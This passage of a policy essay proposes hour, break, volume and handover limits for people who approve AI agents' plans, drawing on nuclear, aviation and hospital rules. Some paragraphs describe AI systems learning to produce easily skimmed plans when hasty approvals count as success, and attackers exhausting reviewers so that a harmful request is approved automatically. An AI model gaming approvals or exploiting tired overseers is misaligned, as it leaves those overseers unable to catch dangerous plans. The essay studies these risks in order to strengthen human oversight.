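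Two details of the nuclear rule would suit plan review. A break within a shift counts as work unless the person has a real chance to nap. Hours spent on other work for the plant also count. Without a similar provision for other work, a programmer could write code for ten hours and then start a full shift approving an agent's plans.

Plants can leave the handover between shifts out of the count of working hours, so they gain nothing by rushing it. But the ten-hour break may then include one handover, and if that takes half an hour, the worker has nine and a half hours left to travel, eat and sleep.

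Each plant must also review its hours once a year. It has to look at people who averaged more than 54 hours a week, received more than one waiver or had a fatigue assessment, and judge whether it has enough staff. Under NRC guidance, workers with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas may declare themselves unfit for duty because of fatigue.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed a new exception for events that force staff to stay on site. According to the law firm Pillsbury, plants could then use other fatigue controls for up to 60 days, and could assess tired workers by video if a trained person was with them. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would also end the plants' annual fatigue reports to the agency, leaving it with less routine information about whether plants follow the limits. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported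 that officials said in March they were on target to have the agency's new rules ready by a November 23 deadline.

A separate proposal for very small reactors is a more useful model. According to Pillsbury, an operator could design its own fitness-for-duty programme if no credible human error could cause a radiation dose above 1 rem, or if the reactor would stay within that dose after an accident without human action. The rule would then be stricter where one person's mistake could do more harm. Rules for plan review could follow the same principle, with strict hour limits for people reviewing plans that could shut down a hospital's systems and none for people reviewing plans to reformat a spreadsheet.

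The nuclear rule shows that a regulator can write detailed hour limits for people who mostly watch automated equipment, but it is not evidence that working 16 hours is safe.

Hour limits also can't fix a badly designed job. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the EDPS, the safety driver, who was supposed to supervise the car, was watching a television show on a phone. The NTSB found that the distraction kept the driver from acting in time, and that Uber's system did too little to make sure the driver was paying attention. More sleep would probably not have helped someone who had so little to do for most of the drive.

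### The argument for limits

The argument rests on five claims:

1. Reviewing a plan depends on attention.
2. Lack of sleep weakens attention.
3. Reviewers can't tell how much their attention has weakened.
4. A missed flaw can be very costly.
5. Hour limits prevent more harm than they cause.

Reviewers need to pay attention, but attention alone is not enough. Programmers who missed hidden flaws had often chosen the wrong check, and it is unclear whether more sleep would help someone choose a better one.

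The best-supported findings are that lack of sleep weakens attention and that people underestimate how much it affects them. We don't know how large the effect is on real reviewers, and even the large airport study of night screening did not record sleep.

The damage from a missed flaw depends on the plan. Suppose night reviewers see 10,000 plans a year, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and lack of sleep raises their miss rate from 50% to 60%. They would let through six dangerous plans a year instead of five. If better rest prevented that extra miss and cost $300,000 a year in extra staff, it would pay for itself if a dangerous plan did more than $300,000 of damage on average. Many plans for a power grid or a hospital would meet that test, but most plans for a marketing website would not. The miss rates are invented because no study has measured how much sleep loss changes them in plan review.

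Hour limits do more good than harm only under certain conditions. With limits in place, serious errors fell in the Harvard trial, where more interns shared the work, but rose in the children's intensive care units where each resident had more patients. A limit on reviewers' hours should therefore come with more reviewers or fewer plans. Otherwise, employers may also quietly relax the limit when they run short of staff, as aviation regulators have done.

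### Objections

People who review plans can usually set their own pace, and a plan can often wait until morning. Both weaken the case for hour limits. English mammogram readers, who worked at their own pace, showed no clear decline in cancer detection over a session.

But an employer can pressure people to rush even self-paced work. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an automated system that Australia used between 2016 and 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Staff were supposed to check its debt notices, but many let them through without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume. Reviewers also can't set their own pace if the software carries out a plan unless somebody objects. The simplest protection is to treat no response as a refusal, so that no plan runs until a rested person has approved it.

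A more serious objection is that the number of prompts a person reviews matters more than the hours they work. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. A well-rested person could reach that number in a morning, and no rest rule would prevent it.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus supports this objection. In its companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them, and that this kind of oversight is "already showing strain". They recommend asking for human decisions only at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and requiring fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, raise a similar concern about oversight that "saturates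 faster than humans can intervene".

Checking everything is also discouraging. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating.

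Fewer requests would probably help more than shorter shifts, but reviewers would still need rest because each remaining decision would matter more and they would make some of them at night. Tired reviewers could also undermine the plan to relax approvals over time. If an organisation judges an agent's reliability by how often people approve its actions, inattentive approvals will make the agent look safer than it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a similar problem in training, where developers treat hasty approvals as success and the system learns to produce plans that are easy to skim.

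An attacker might deliberately exploit reviewers' tiredness. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear down the people who approve an agent's actions. If there is a cap on how many requests a reviewer handles, further requests should therefore wait once the reviewer reaches it. If the software approved them automatically, an attacker could send harmless requests until the reviewer reached the cap and then send the harmful one.

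Shorter shifts mean more handovers, which can lose context. The loss should be slight when plans are small and unrelated, because a reviewer can finish one before the next person takes over. It could be large for a plan that takes two days to understand, but the same reviewer can usually rest overnight and continue in the morning instead of handing it over.

Automated checkers don't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment, adding a human tester would hardly have improved on the checker alone. These are good reasons to rely mainly on the checker for single commands, especially at night. They aren't enough to justify doing the same for whole plans, where a reviewer may have information about the organisation's aims that the checker lacks.

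In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider a related objection, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. But a legal requirement doesn't make an exhausted reviewer useful. If the automated checker catches nearly everything a person would, an organisation may gain more from improving the checker than from paying for a night shift.

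Finally, strict limits make reviewers more expensive, so organisations may send them fewer plans. Dropping trivial reviews would be harmless, but to protect the important ones, a rule has to specify which plans need a person's approval, and it has to do so before anyone works out the cost. Singapore's framework for AI agents, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. An employer could still label a risky plan as routine, so someone outside the review team should check a sample of those labels.

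### A live post and a single large plan

Much of the disagreement goes away once urgent reviews are separated from reviews that can wait. Suppose a company's AI agents propose repairs when its computer network fails. Failures happen at all hours, and the person on duty has perhaps ten minutes to approve each repair. Like an air traffic controller on a quiet night, the reviewer can't choose when to work and may have to judge a dangerous plan at 4 a.m. after hours with nothing to do.

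An engineer who has a week to review a plan for moving a bank's payment records to a new system can stop when tired, reread a difficult part and sleep before deciding. Compulsory breaks every two hours would add little, and changing reviewers halfway through could do harm.

The engineer's main risk comes from a deadline. If the move has to happen on Sunday and the plan changes on Saturday, the engineer may approve the final version late at night after 15 hours of work. A single limit would cover this by barring anyone from approving a high-stakes plan more than, say, 12 hours after starting work. Someone who got up an hour or two before work would then have been awake for at most 14 hours at approval, less than the roughly 16 hours after which lapses built up in the Pennsylvania experiment. The exact number is a judgement, but the employer can check compliance from ordinary records.

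### Breaks, rotation and planted errors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that employers of people who oversee AI agents enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and split high-stakes or long-running oversight into shifts among several people. Rotation could also mean alternating between doing a task with AI and without it, which would help people keep the skills they need to judge the AI's work.

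Breaks and rotation don't depend on the reviewer's judgement, so they still work when that judgement is failing. The proposals don't specify how long a session or a shift should last. They are based on earlier research, and the paper doesn't test them on people who review AI systems.

The paper also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer missed one, the employer could order a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is weak evidence of tiredness, but a compulsory break would do little harm even if the person was rested. Retraining or a bad performance review should depend on results from many shifts.

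Another proposal is to track how long reviews take. It would be a warning sign if someone began reviewing plans faster while approving the same share of them, or spent no longer on complex plans than on simple ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data for other purposes. Reviewers who know the software times them could also leave a plan open while they do something else.

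The EDPS suggests that two people review important decisions, either one after the other or at the same time without seeing each other's answer. Independent review removes the temptation to agree with a colleague. For an irreversible plan, the second reviewer should ideally be on a day shift in another time zone, so that they are not both tired at once.

### A rule in four layers

A rule for live posts has to deal separately with sleep, time on task, volume and handover, because a measure that helps with one may do nothing for the others. These limits are a starting point:

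| Layer | Possible rule for a live post | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rest and night work | 12 hours off between shifts; shifts of at most 10 hours by day and 8 at night; all work counts | Evidence for the need, analogy for the numbers |
| Continuous time | A break after 2 hours at one's own pace, or after 30 to 40 minutes when plans arrive quickly | Mixed evidence from other jobs |
| Volume | A maximum number of plans per hour; further plans wait | Mostly analogy |
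| Handover | A written summary, which the incoming reviewer restates | Evidence from hospitals, analogy for AI plans |

The rules on rest and night work have the strongest support, from laboratory studies and from research on how little controllers sleep before night shifts. Twelve hours off should leave time for eight hours of sleep after travel, meals and washing, at least when the time off falls at night. No study shows that 12 hours off is much safer than 11.

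An eight-hour night shift still runs through the circadian low. The organisation can reduce the risk further by reviewing only urgent plans at night. If it has offices in three time zones, each office can review plans during its own daytime, so nobody works at night. That requires at least three handovers a day, and few small organisations could do it.

The baggage studies suggest that how long reviewers work without a break should depend on the pace of the work. The two-hour limit comes from air traffic control, where its scientific basis is uncertain. Breaks do little harm compared with a missed danger, so a cautious limit is reasonable until somebody tests it on plan reviewers.

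How many plans a person should review depends on the plans. Programmers who recognised a hidden flaw in an agent's code took 10.8 minutes on average, or between five and six tasks an hour. They spent part of that time on repairs, and the tasks were short, so an organisation could use this figure only as a starting point. It could then plant errors in plans to find the pace at which its reviewers begin to miss more of them, and set a limit for each reviewer, as American laboratories must for people who examine cervical smears.

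A cap on decisions per hour is easier to justify than a cap on decisions per day. The Swedish nurses showed no sign of decision fatigue late in a shift, but at airports, a high pace did harm within an hour. The daily total could still matter for permission prompts.

The model for the handover is I-PASS, the structured method from children's hospitals. For plan review, the summary should list the plans still open, what the outgoing reviewer has checked and what worried them. Overlapping shifts by fifteen minutes would give the incoming reviewer time to ask questions before approving anything.

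Enforcing these limits should be easier than in hospitals, where residents report their own hours. Approvals go through software that records who approved each plan and when. The same software could block approvals from anyone who had passed the limit, unless a manager granted a waiver that an inspector could see. It wouldn't measure how long the person had slept, and people could evade the limit by sharing accounts.

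### How many reviewers one post needs

A post staffed around the clock needs cover for 168 hours a week. Someone with a 40-hour contract works about 34 hours a week on average if holidays, illness and training take up 15% of their time. Dividing 168 by 34 gives 4.9, so one post needs about five people, before counting cover for breaks.

Breaks raise the number of reviewers needed because each reviewer spends less of the shift reviewing. With a 30-minute break after every two hours of review, a reviewer works for 80% of the shift. With a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, the share falls to two thirds.

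| Breaks | Share of shift spent reviewing | People for one post | People for two independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| 30 minutes after every 2 hours | 80% | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 10 minutes after every 20 | 67% | 7.4 | 14.8 |

The figures in the table are for reviewers who do no other useful work during their breaks. If they can do other work away from the screen, as baggage screeners do when they search bags, the breaks add less to the number of staff needed. A 15-minute overlap at each of the 21 weekly shift changes would add about 0.15 of a person.

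An organisation that hired only enough people to meet the nuclear limits would have a smaller team. Three people covering one post around the clock would average 56 hours a week, just over the limit of 54, while four would average 42. The legal minimum is therefore four, without allowing for holidays or illness. An hour limit can prevent the worst schedules and still leave a team with too few people to cover absences.

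Closing the post at night would reduce the number of reviewers needed by more than regular breaks would increase it. If all plans were held between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the post would need cover for 112 hours a week. That takes 3.3 people without breaks, or 4.1 with 30 minutes off after every two hours. Staffing the post around the clock takes 4.9 people, even without breaks.
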